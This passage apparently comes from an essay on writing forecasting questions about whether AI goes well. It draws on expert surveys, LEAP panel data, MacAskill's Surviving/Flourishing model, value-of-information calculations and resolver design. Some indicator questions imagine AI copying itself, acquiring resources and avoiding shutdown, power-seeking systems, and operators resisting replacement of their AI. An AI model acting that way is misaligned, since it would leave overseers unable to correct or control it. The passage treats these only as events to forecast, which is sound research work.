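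Nobody can observe a 2050 without AI, so a question that compares the real 2050 with that world needs a baseline that its author sets in advance, like the 1.5% growth above. But incomes could fall short of the baseline for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic that slowed growth, and the question would still resolve as if AI were to blame.

### A scale from extremely good to extremely bad

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a five-step scale that later surveys copied. They contacted about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 responses. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, in the weaker sense mentioned earlier of AI that matches a typical human at most jobs. They then divided 100% among five kinds of overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The mean answers were:

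| Group | Extremely good | Good overall | Roughly neutral | Bad overall | Extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
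| Everyone | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The overall 18% for "extremely bad" depends on who answered. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses and were the most worried. Giving the four groups equal weight would lower the figure to 14%.

The paper's abstract also makes the result look like a forecast about superintelligence, though the question mentioned only high-level machine intelligence, which needn't be better than a typical human. The abstract mentions the move to superintelligence and then gives a chance of about one in three that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad.

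The AI Impacts surveys adopted the scale in 2016 with two changes. High-level machine intelligence now had to beat human workers at every task, and the example of an extremely bad outcome became human extinction. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report median answers of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from extremely good to extremely bad. (Because these are medians, they needn't add up to 100%.)

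Experts' 18% estimate for "extremely bad" is a mean, while the 5% estimate from three years later is a median, so the two figures don't show how much experts' views changed. A few very worried people can raise a mean a lot without affecting the median. In 2023, for example, the mean was the 9% mentioned earlier (down from 14% in 2022), but the median was still 5%.

The 2023 results also show why "optimist" is a poor description of a forecast. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

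Someone who gives 70% to the two good steps and 30% to extremely bad is an optimist by this measure, and so is someone who gives 70% to the good steps and 30% to neutral. Only the first thinks AI could well cause something like human extinction. The scale is clearly better than asking "Will AI be good for humanity?" because a yes-or-no question would lose this difference.

It still leaves most of the choices above to the respondent. "Impact" suggests a comparison with a world without such machines, but the question doesn't specify one, and "in the long run" could mean 50 years or a million. The good end of the scale also has no example, so one respondent might use "extremely good" for a world without poverty, while another might save it for something close to the best possible future.

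### AI's effect on the United States

One LEAP panel question has a narrower scope and a time limit. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. These are shares of people, not probabilities, so the 57.5% could include both experts who were almost certain of a positive impact and experts who only just leaned that way.

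Experts' answers about specific effects were much more mixed. Most expected AI to make people better at solving problems (72.7%) and making difficult decisions (58.3%), but 68.4% expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered every question, at least a quarter expected both a positive overall impact and worse relationships. Each expert's overall answer therefore depends on how much they think relationships matter, which nobody recorded.

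Pew Research Center (2025) got similar results from experts, 56% of whom expected a very or somewhat positive impact on the country over 20 years. But only 17% of the public agreed, compared with 42% in LEAP. LEAP pays members of the public to fill in a survey about AI roughly every month, so they may have thought about it more than most people. The two results also came out about a year apart. Pew's figure is safer to quote for what Americans in general think.

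Survey results also depend on the mix of experts. Pew Research Center found that 74% of the male experts it surveyed expected AI to be good for the economy, compared with 57% of the women. For the environment, the figures were 43% and 18%. A panel with a different share of women could produce a different overall result even if nobody changed their mind.

### A scale for size only

LEAP also uses the Technological Richter Scale, which measures how large AI's impact is, not whether it is good. Nate Silver based it on the scale for earthquakes, so each level stands for roughly ten times the impact of the one below. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the version that panelists saw:

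| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel |
| 10 | An event that defines an epoch | The rise of humans |

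The experts' 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture by 2040 is the sum of 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. They gave level 8 another 35%. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups had come to expect a bigger impact, but we can't tell from these figures whether they had become more hopeful.

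In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi quotes Silver's explanation of the scale, which includes terrible outcomes at the top. Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9, partly because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, and would give AI a 10 if it took control of the planet from humans. Zvi thinks AI would probably be extraordinarily good if it stopped at level 8, but that the odds are against us at level 10. For anyone who shares this view, a rise in the expected level would be bad news.

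LEAP's wording is also ambiguous because it refers to AI's "net impact". If "net" means benefits minus harms, a technology that cured cancer and started a world war might get a low score despite its enormous effects. The examples suggest that the institute meant the overall size of the impact, but a panelist could reasonably read it either way. The institute said it would never resolve the question because it is "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

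A follow-up question for each level could cover whether the result would be good or bad. According to Zvi, Silver considered the two equally likely at level 10. Combined with the LEAP experts' 11%, this would mean a 5.5% chance of an epoch-defining success by 2040 and the same chance of an epoch-defining disaster. If a bad result were four times as likely as a good one, the chances would be 2.2% for success and 8.8% for disaster.

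### Surviving and flourishing

In a series of essays, MacAskill argues for estimating separately how likely we are to avoid catastrophe and how good the future will be if we do. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in the series, calls these "Surviving" and "Flourishing". Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future with almost no value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that, as a percentage of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future.

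MacAskill illustrates this with numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance of survival and, in that case, a future worth 10% of the best one. Their product is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

The 10% seems pessimistic, but MacAskill thinks that even what most people would call a utopia could fall far short of the best possible future. Medieval peasants imagined a land of plenty called Cockaigne, and they might well think that people in rich countries live there now. We still see a lot wrong with these countries, and people in the future may see as much wrong with our idea of utopia.

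MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, defines the best feasible future as one so good that you think there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one, and a future with almost no value as one worth less than 0.1% of that. These definitions make the arithmetic clear, but the best feasible future then depends on what each forecaster thinks is possible. A forecaster who imagines galaxies full of happy digital minds might give Flourishing 1%, and one who imagines only a peaceful, prosperous Earth might give it 60%, even if they expect the same future. A survey that averaged their answers would combine percentages measured against different best futures.

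The two estimates also affect each other. In one of MacAskill's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run world | 38% | 1% |

The average risk is 20% and average Flourishing is 10%. If we learn that someone's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, where catastrophes are more common. The future that was saved is therefore worth only about 1.9% of the best one, so preventing the catastrophe did about a fifth as much good as we would estimate from the 10% average.

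Forecasters should adjust in the opposite direction. Survival is evidence that the world is well run, so assuming it should raise Flourishing from 10% to 12%. Multiplying the two averages (80% × 10%) gives an expected value of 8%, but the correct figure is 9.6% (0.5 × 0.98 × 19% + 0.5 × 0.62 × 1%). Question writers should therefore include the condition "if we avoid catastrophe" when they ask how good the future will be.

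MacAskill accepts that the argument about scale fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. In his model, Flourishing has more room for improvement whenever its percentage is lower than the chance of survival. With his figure of 10% for Flourishing, Surviving would have more room only if the risk of catastrophe were above 90%. For someone who puts Flourishing at 50%, a risk above 50% would be enough.

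One reader of the announcement objected that survival might itself be bad if the future contains vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. MacAskill's model assumes that Flourishing is positive on average, so a question based on it should allow negative answers. Another reader doubted that anyone could find reliable ways to make the future flourish, and thought that preventing extinction often looked like one of the safest options. MacAskill considers this kind of doubt the strongest objection. It is a good reason to be careful about what to work on, but a forecaster can accept it and still want both estimates.

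Nobody can measure a future as a percentage of the best possible one, so the essays don't provide a question that a resolver could settle. MacAskill's idea of "viatopia" is more useful to question writers because some of its likely features can be observed. The term means a society that can steer itself towards very good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many moral views, many futures still open to it, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

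### A small set of questions

In Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, forecasters predict 30 measures of human progress over the next century. The draft below uses four measures, all for 2050. The last column applies them to the invented 2050 scenario with three powerful companies.

| Measure | Question | Answer in the invented 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Will adults worldwide rate their lives at least half a point higher, on average, than in 2026, on a scale from 0 to 10? | Unknown |
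| Median income | Will the world's median income, after tax and inflation, have grown by more than 1.5% a year since 2026? | No |
| Political freedom | Will most people live in countries whose elections an index named in advance rates as free and fair? | Possibly yes |
| Ability to reverse decisions about AI | In all of the ten largest economies, will the elected government have shown in a test that it can replace the AI systems running a major public service within 90 days, even if their operator objects? | No |

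All four describe the state of the world, which depends on more than AI. To estimate AI's contribution, forecasters could give each probability twice, once assuming that governments halt the development of more capable AI in 2027 and once assuming that they don't. The comparison would be imperfect, because governments that could agree on a halt would probably cooperate more in other ways too. The set also leaves out animals, AI systems and everyone born after 2050.

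Life satisfaction surveys let people judge their lives by their own values and could pick up harms that income misses, such as the weaker relationships that most LEAP experts expect. But people get used to comfort and hardship, and those under a dictatorship may be afraid to complain. AI systems could also keep people content by influencing what they want. Average life satisfaction covers only survivors, so a disaster that killed the unhappiest billion people would raise it.

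The income question is worth asking even if we already have a good forecast for AGI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than how fast AI will progress. But median income leaves out free AI services and can rise while the poorest tenth of people starve. It could also be high if machines do all the work and everyone lives on payments that a few companies could stop.

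Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* offers a recent model for questions about political freedom. It describes a LEAP survey on topics including democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. An index of elections can miss a loss of power outside elections. In the invented 2050, for example, the votes might be fair, but the winners can't overrule the companies that run the AI systems used by the courts and the army.

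The question about reversing decisions is meant to catch that. It requires a test because a lack of reversals might only mean that people were satisfied with the systems they had. Even a successful test is limited evidence. The operator might cooperate in an exercise that everyone knows is temporary but resist when its whole business is at stake. A government that can replace the system for issuing passports might be unable to replace the one that controls its weapons. Voters could also keep the power to replace the systems but never use it, because they get all their advice from those systems.

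## Replacing one vague question with several measurable ones

Together, the four measures proposed for 2050 would give us a lot of evidence about whether AI had gone well, though none of them would settle the question. The same approach works for other vague concepts. The question writer keeps the concept as the target and asks about several measurable events that bear on it. For each of these indicator questions, forecasters estimate how likely a yes is and how much the answer would change their forecast for the target.

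Tetlock's tournament could include questions about Spanish bond yields but not about the stability of the eurozone. This method adds an estimate of how much the yields would tell us about that stability. A resolver can settle the questions about indicators such as bond yields without judging whether the eurozone is stable.

The answers can also show that two people understand the target differently. If AI replaced most programmers, one person might become much more confident that it had reached human level, while another might not change their forecast at all. They may well mean different things by "human level".

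### How much an answer is worth

The value of information of a question is how much learning its answer is expected to change a forecast on another question. It is high if the answer could change the forecast a lot and the forecaster isn't already nearly sure what the answer will be. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in uncertainty:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

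Here p is the current forecast for the target and q is the chance that the indicator question resolves yes. The forecast becomes p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%.

Rosenberg and colleagues published a worked example with their 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI risk sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. In the example, a forecaster gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance, then considers a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower the forecast of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

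| Answer | Chance | New forecast | Size of change | Chance × change | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 18.8 points | 3.76 points | 0.335 bits |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 4.7 points | 3.76 points | 0.878 bits |

The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, the same as the original forecast. This must be true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected the answer to raise their forecast on average should raise it now. Researchers therefore need to ask for only one of the two new forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what people would believe after a yes and calculated the other forecast.

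The expected size of the change is 3.76 + 3.76, or about 7.5 percentage points. The value of information is the entropy of a 25% forecast, 0.811 bits, minus the average entropy after the answer, 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits. That leaves 0.042 bits, about 5% of the original uncertainty. A perfect question, which revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, would remove all 0.811 bits. An answer of no leaves this forecaster less certain, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is, but uncertainty falls on average.

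Rosenberg and colleagues chose the numbers in this imaginary example to match a real result. Among concerned participants, each person's most informative question removed a median of about 5% of their uncertainty. Among sceptics, the median was nearly 10%. The equivalent example for sceptics is a forecaster who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% after a yes, which again has a 20% chance, or to 0.41% after a no. This forecaster would move by less than one percentage point on average, but the question removes a larger share of the uncertainty because there was so little to begin with.

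A question can have a low value of information and still describe an important warning sign. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed people in two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. But sceptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

### The Conditional Trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) spent about an hour interviewing each of 21 experts and three superforecasters on whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees had to name events, usually one for each of three dates, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of that probability. They could win $1,000 if one of their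 ideas led to one of the best questions.

Question writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, a few of them unfinished. They sometimes changed a threshold or dropped a condition to keep a yes from being too unlikely.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute forecasting each question. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well ranked the questions in their place. After this filter and a later addition, 13 of the interview questions remained. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each, while 11 concerned experts each answered a few chosen at random. Each question's score was its value of information as a percentage of the maximum possible, averaged over each group. Some of the highest-scoring questions are below.

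| Question and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel finds that the global response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk (2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from things like their money, voting, travel or the internet (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
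| AI spending is high, experts find it very hard to align AI with human intentions, and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The order is unreliable because, with so few respondents, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' average of 3.55% for the 2030 question comes mostly from one person, whose score was 25%. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. That one person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

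The same answer to the last question can mean different things to different people. If no aligned, highly capable system existed by 2070, experts would become more worried, while superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would assume that nobody had built a highly capable system of any kind.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked superforecasters about ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The question about the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test, a possible way to settle a market on AGI, scored only 0.27%.

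The comparison favoured the interview questions because the same superforecasters had helped to select them for their value of information, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. To check the effect of this filter, the team had included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the rankings. Those two averaged 0.14%, almost the same as the platform questions' 0.12%. Two questions are too few to be sure, but much of the advantage may have come from writing many questions and discarding the weak ones, rather than from the interviews. However, the filter was poor at predicting what experts would find informative, as they ranked one of the two random picks second among the questions for 2030.

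The process took a lot of work, so it would be useful if AI could write the questions. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models each write an indicator question for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They measured how much the market's price moved around the time the indicator resolved. Indicators from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen time and 0.129 for the best time in hindsight. Five of the eight models did not do significantly better than random timing. More capable models generally scored higher, so models released since then may do better.

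### Why the best questions explained so little

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would bring sceptics and concerned participants closer together. One of the best for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. (This is separate from the 5% in the worked example, which is about one person's uncertainty.)

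The median sceptic gave the METR question a 1% chance of resolving yes, and a yes would have raised their estimate only from 0.1% to 1%. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Events by 2030 can also reveal only a limited amount about the 70 years after that. In the Conditional Trees study, experts found questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, with an average score of 5.9% compared with 0.6%. But someone making decisions now may not be able to wait for those answers.

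For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried, and concerned participants would learn most from whether certain AI safety researchers had become less worried. These questions are easy to resolve, but they don't identify which events would change those people's minds.

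Several modest indicators could together change a forecast a lot, but we can't simply add their effects. Suppose a yes on either of two questions would raise a forecast from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. If the two answers are independent pieces of evidence, two yeses would double the odds twice, to 4:3, or 57%. But if the questions nearly always have the same answer, the second yes adds almost nothing and the forecast should stay near 40%.

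McCaslin and colleagues checked this by asking seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no for four of the best questions. In the earlier survey, yes answers to the four questions multiplied the group's risk estimates by averages of 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Multiplying these together gives about 1,400, which would raise an average forecast of 0.25% to well above 100%. When the superforecasters considered the combinations directly, four yeses multiplied their risk estimate by only 10.7. The comparison is rough, because a few extreme answers inflated the separate averages, but it shows why forecasters need to consider related questions together. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, so their study can't show how much of the gap several answers would close.

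How much weight to give each indicator is also a judgment, and people find it hard to make. Someone who gives the target a 1% chance and the indicator a 20% chance can't consistently give the target more than a 5% chance if the indicator occurs, since 20% of 5% is 1%. Many superforecasters broke this rule at first, and the survey had to prompt them to revise their answers. Even consistent weights may be wrong, and nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts about events decades away.

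The weights don't measure cause and effect either. A forecaster might become more worried if the US passed strict AI laws, because lawmakers had probably seen something alarming, while thinking the laws themselves reduced the risk. A policymaker who read that forecast as advice against regulation would be mistaken.

A question's wording can make an important subject look irrelevant. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. But for the median person in each group, a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this tendency had no value of information. One participant said the tendency wouldn't be hard to demonstrate.

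Dai and colleagues found a similar effect in a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The price moved sharply when police arrested two people, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. By the time prosecutors brought charges four days later, traders had reacted to most of the news, so the second question scored only 0.002 bits.

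A shared list of questions can also miss the real disagreement. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* says that people often disagree because they see the world differently. It suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of the problem and filling in your own probabilities, which could show whether you disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

### Combining the answers

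Conditional forecasts are best when the indicators are evidence about one later event, such as extinction, and the forecaster plans to revise the estimate as answers come in. Suppose there are two indicators, A and B:

| Outcome | Chance | Forecast for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 10% | 60% |
| Only A happens | 20% | 30% |
| Only B happens | 10% | 40% |
| Neither happens | 60% | 10% |

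Multiplying each chance by its forecast and adding the results gives a 22% forecast for the target today. If A happens, only the first two rows remain possible, and the forecast rises to (10 × 60% + 20 × 30%) / 30 = 40%. If B then does not happen, the forecast falls to 30%.

Asking about every combination of answers accounts for how the questions are related, but each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would need 1,024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) instead pairs the study's extinction question with each of four indicators separately. This is much easier for forecasters, but it doesn't record how the indicators interact.

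A weighted index works better when the questions measure parts of a concept rather than evidence about a later event. Suppose forecasters consider the four measures of AI going well from the previous section and give a 60% chance of a yes for life satisfaction, 40% for income, 70% for political freedom and 20% for the ability to reverse decisions about AI. If each yes earns 25 points, the expected score is 47.5 out of 100. Correlations between the answers don't change the expected score, but they affect the chance of a very high or very low one.

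But the weights matter a lot. If the ability to reverse decisions is worth 70 points and the others 10 each, the expected score falls to 31, although nobody has changed a forecast. With equal weights, a future that gets a yes on every question except that one scores 75, which would look like a success to anyone who didn't check the individual answers. An index makes sense when its users agree on the weights beforehand and want to track the same concept from year to year. If good results elsewhere can't make up for failure on one component, the index also needs a minimum score for that component.

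A list of forecasts is better than a single score when readers have different values or face different decisions. A labour economist can use the income forecast and ignore the rest, while someone worried about losing control of AI can start with the question about that. The list doesn't give a single answer to the original question, and readers may combine the forecasts badly, though its author can help by pointing out which questions are likely to have the same answer. A list is the better default for a concept as contested as AI going well, and anyone who wants a single score can add their own weights.

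## Deciding how precise to be and who resolves the question

Splitting a vague concept into several questions multiplies the work, because someone has to write each question, every forecaster has to read it, and a resolver has to settle it. An exact question can take days to write and may still not ask what people wanted to know, but a one-line question written in a minute may produce an answer nobody can use. How much care to take depends on how valuable a usable answer would be and how likely each kind of wording is to fail.

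### The costs on each side

Whoever writes a precise question has to imagine odd outcomes, find data sources and test the wording on other people. Every forecaster then has to read the result. LEAP's question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030 ran to three and a half pages, for a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. If each of them took ten minutes to read it, that would add up to about 290 hours. On a site that relies on volunteers, long criteria can also put people off, making the question uncompelling in Gil's sense and leaving the asker with fewer and more careless forecasts.

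Precision can also cause a mismatch, because each condition that makes a question easier to resolve is another way for the answer to differ from what the asker wanted to know. Whether this harms the forecasters or the people who use their forecasts depends on whether the forecasters notice it. In the North Korean missile contract, traders who noticed the confirmation rule could forecast the Pentagon's behaviour, which misled anyone who read the price as a forecast about missiles. Traders who overlooked the rule gave a useful forecast about missiles but lost their money.

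Loose wording leads to disputes. If the resolver annuls the question, forecasters have wasted their time and the asker gets no answer. If an arbiter settles it in a way nobody could have predicted, the scores partly reflect luck. Gil mentions that scammers made money on an old version of Augur, a prediction market, by creating invalid questions.

Loose wording can also do harm even if nobody disputes how the question is resolved. If half the forecasters give 10% for a strict reading and the other half give 50% for a lenient one, the average is 30%, which no forecaster gave for either reading. If the question is about 2060, it may be decades before anyone notices that the forecasters read it differently.

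### A worked example

These costs can go into one formula, with everything measured in hours of work:

Total cost = hours spent + (chance of an unusable answer × value of a usable answer)

The value of a usable answer is the largest number of hours the asker would spend to get one. Suppose a research group wants 100 people to forecast whether AI will have replaced most translators by 2032. The loose version of the question gives no further detail. The panel version adds a paragraph explaining what "replaced" means, and four labour economists decide the answer in 2032. The precise version specifies the countries, occupation codes, employment statistics and size of the fall in employment. The figures below are invented.

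| | Loose | Panel | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and testing | 1 hour | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Reading by 100 forecasters | 5 hours (3 minutes each) | 20 hours (12 minutes each) | 50 hours (30 minutes each) |
| Resolving | Negligible | 16 hours (4 people, 4 hours each) | Negligible |
| **Hours spent** | **6** | **44** | **70** |
| **Chance of an unusable answer** | **25%** | **10%** | **5%** |
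| Total cost if a usable answer is worth 100 hours | 31 | 54 | 75 |
| Total cost if it is worth 400 hours | 106 | 84 | 90 |
| Total cost if it is worth 1,000 hours | 256 | 144 | 120 |

The panel takes 38 hours more than the loose question and lowers the chance of failure by 15 percentage points, so it is the better choice if a usable answer is worth more than 38 / 0.15, or about 253 hours. The precise question takes 26 hours more than the panel and lowers the chance of failure by another 5 points, so it is better than the panel if a usable answer is worth more than 26 / 0.05, or 520 hours.

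Now suppose the precise question sometimes measures the wrong thing. Agencies might have their staff only check machine translations but still call them translators. The employment statistics would barely change, and the question would resolve no. If 19% of the answers that resolve cleanly are about the wrong thing, the chance of an unusable answer rises from 5% to 5% + 0.95 × 19%, or about 23%. The precise question then costs more than the panel and fails more often, so the panel is better however valuable the answer is.

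Even a much lower mismatch rate matters. If the answer is worth 1,000 hours, the precise question beats the panel only if its total failure rate is below 7.4%. The formula also understates the harm of mismatches, because it treats every unusable answer as worth nothing. People may act on a mismatched answer, whereas the asker at least knows that an annulled question failed.

The number of forecasters matters too, because reading accounts for most of the hours a precise question takes. With ten forecasters instead of 100, the precise question takes 25 hours and the panel takes 26. Without a mismatch, there would then be no reason to use the panel.

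### Letting someone decide

Gil argues that some ambiguity can be useful when exact criteria are likely to mismatch a question's purpose, because a trusted arbiter can then resolve the question according to that purpose. Such an arbiter could have resolved the missile contract as yes. The labour economists could likewise look at what translators do all day rather than their job titles.

Forecasters then have to predict the resolver's decision as well as the event. Gil replies that this is a minor problem when the question's purpose is clear and the resolver is trustworthy, since forecasters can simply predict the event. That argument is convincing for missiles but less so for AGI, because informed people look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

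Suppose a forecaster gives AGI, as they understand the term, a probability p of arriving by the deadline. They think the resolver would say yes with probability s if it had arrived and with probability f if it hadn't. Their forecast for the question should be:

p × s + (1 − p) × f

With p = 30%, s = 90% and f = 10%, this is 27% + 7% = 34%. Another forecaster who also gives AGI a 30% chance but expects a cautious resolver, with s = 70% and f = 0, should answer 21%. Their answers differ by 13 percentage points only because they expect the resolver to behave differently. An asker who also collects s and f can recover p by subtracting f from the answer and dividing by s − f. For the first forecaster, that gives (34% − 10%) / 80% = 30%.

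In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so he alone would resolve the question. Hadshar reports that, among people who also completed a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and the median expert gave it 45.5%. The later survey instead used a definition under which cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or cause a comparably profound transformation. The median forecasts for this were only 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts, even though the deadline was 2070.

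More people answered the second question than the first, and only the first offered rewards for accuracy, so the two sets of forecasts aren't fully comparable. Still, an event shouldn't become less likely when it has 20 more years to happen. Many forecasters probably expected Bostrom to say yes to something well short of replacing all human labour, but we can't tell what from their answers. A single resolver may also change their mind or die. The tournament's question ran to 2100, when Bostrom would turn 127, so any question like it needs a rule for choosing a successor.

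### Asking whether most of a panel agrees

A panel of several hundred people resolves LEAP's AGI question. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them a definition of AGI, and the answer is yes if more than half of them agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The definition limits what panelists can disagree about, and the majority requirement prevents any one person with unusual views from deciding the answer.

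Under this rule, the institute also doesn't have to test an AI system in every non-physical occupation, but the panelists won't have done that either. They will vote based on news reports, published tests and what they have seen in their own jobs, so the panel's size may add less reliability than it seems to. If three people each have an 80% chance of judging correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three rely on the same report and are therefore all right or all wrong together, the figure is still 80%, and adding 300 people who read the same report won't improve it.

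The result can also depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 55% of the computer scientists and 40% of the economists think AGI exists. If the panel had equal numbers of each, 47.5% would vote yes and the question would resolve no. If 70% of the members were computer scientists, 50.5% would vote yes and it would resolve yes. The institute announced plans to run LEAP through 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a panel that nobody has chosen yet, and forecasters have to guess who will be on it.

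Another question in the same survey could be resolved without a vote. Respondents forecast when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. These dates don't depend on anyone's opinion about what AGI means. However, METR could stop updating the benchmark, and success at software tasks is weak evidence of how well AI would do most other office jobs.

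The majority vote is reasonable for a concept as broad as AGI, because a more exact test would have to sample hundreds of occupations and would probably still leave out something important. But the forecast is about agreement among panelists, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

### When a share of votes looks like a probability

LEAP's scenario question shows how easily people lose track of this. The question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The institute first reported the expected share of votes for "rapid" as the probability of that scenario. A footnote gave a third interpretation, the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

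The three versions can have different correct answers. For example, a panelist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't.

| What the panelist might report | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 20% |
| Probability that most of the panel chooses "rapid" | 20% |
| Average share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% |
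| Median of the possible shares | 10% |

The institute scored answers by squared error, so the panelist's best answer was 24%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 10%. Another panelist who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but thought that 24% of the panel would misjudge it, should also have answered 24%. Readers therefore can't work out from the published share what probability panelists gave to rapid progress.

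Some panelists may not have answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it, and few people work out an optimal answer under a scoring rule during a long survey.

Besides correcting the wording, the institute's researchers accepted that calling a scenario the best match among three is a weaker claim than saying it came true. They still defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, so nobody could score the forecasts without a vote. They said that asking about the panel's choice also separates a panelist's forecast from their own opinion, which is useful if they would choose "rapid" whatever happened. They added that this was one of 18 questions and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

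These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify leaving out other questions. Critics suggested also asking for each panelist's own probability. Nobody could score that answer, but most readers wanted to know it, and asking for it would have added only a line to a question already over three pages long.

People also disagreed about the question's content, despite its length. One critic thought even the slow scenario was close to AGI, partly because it included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. According to one of the institute's researchers, others thought the scenario had already happened.

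### The AGI clause in a contract

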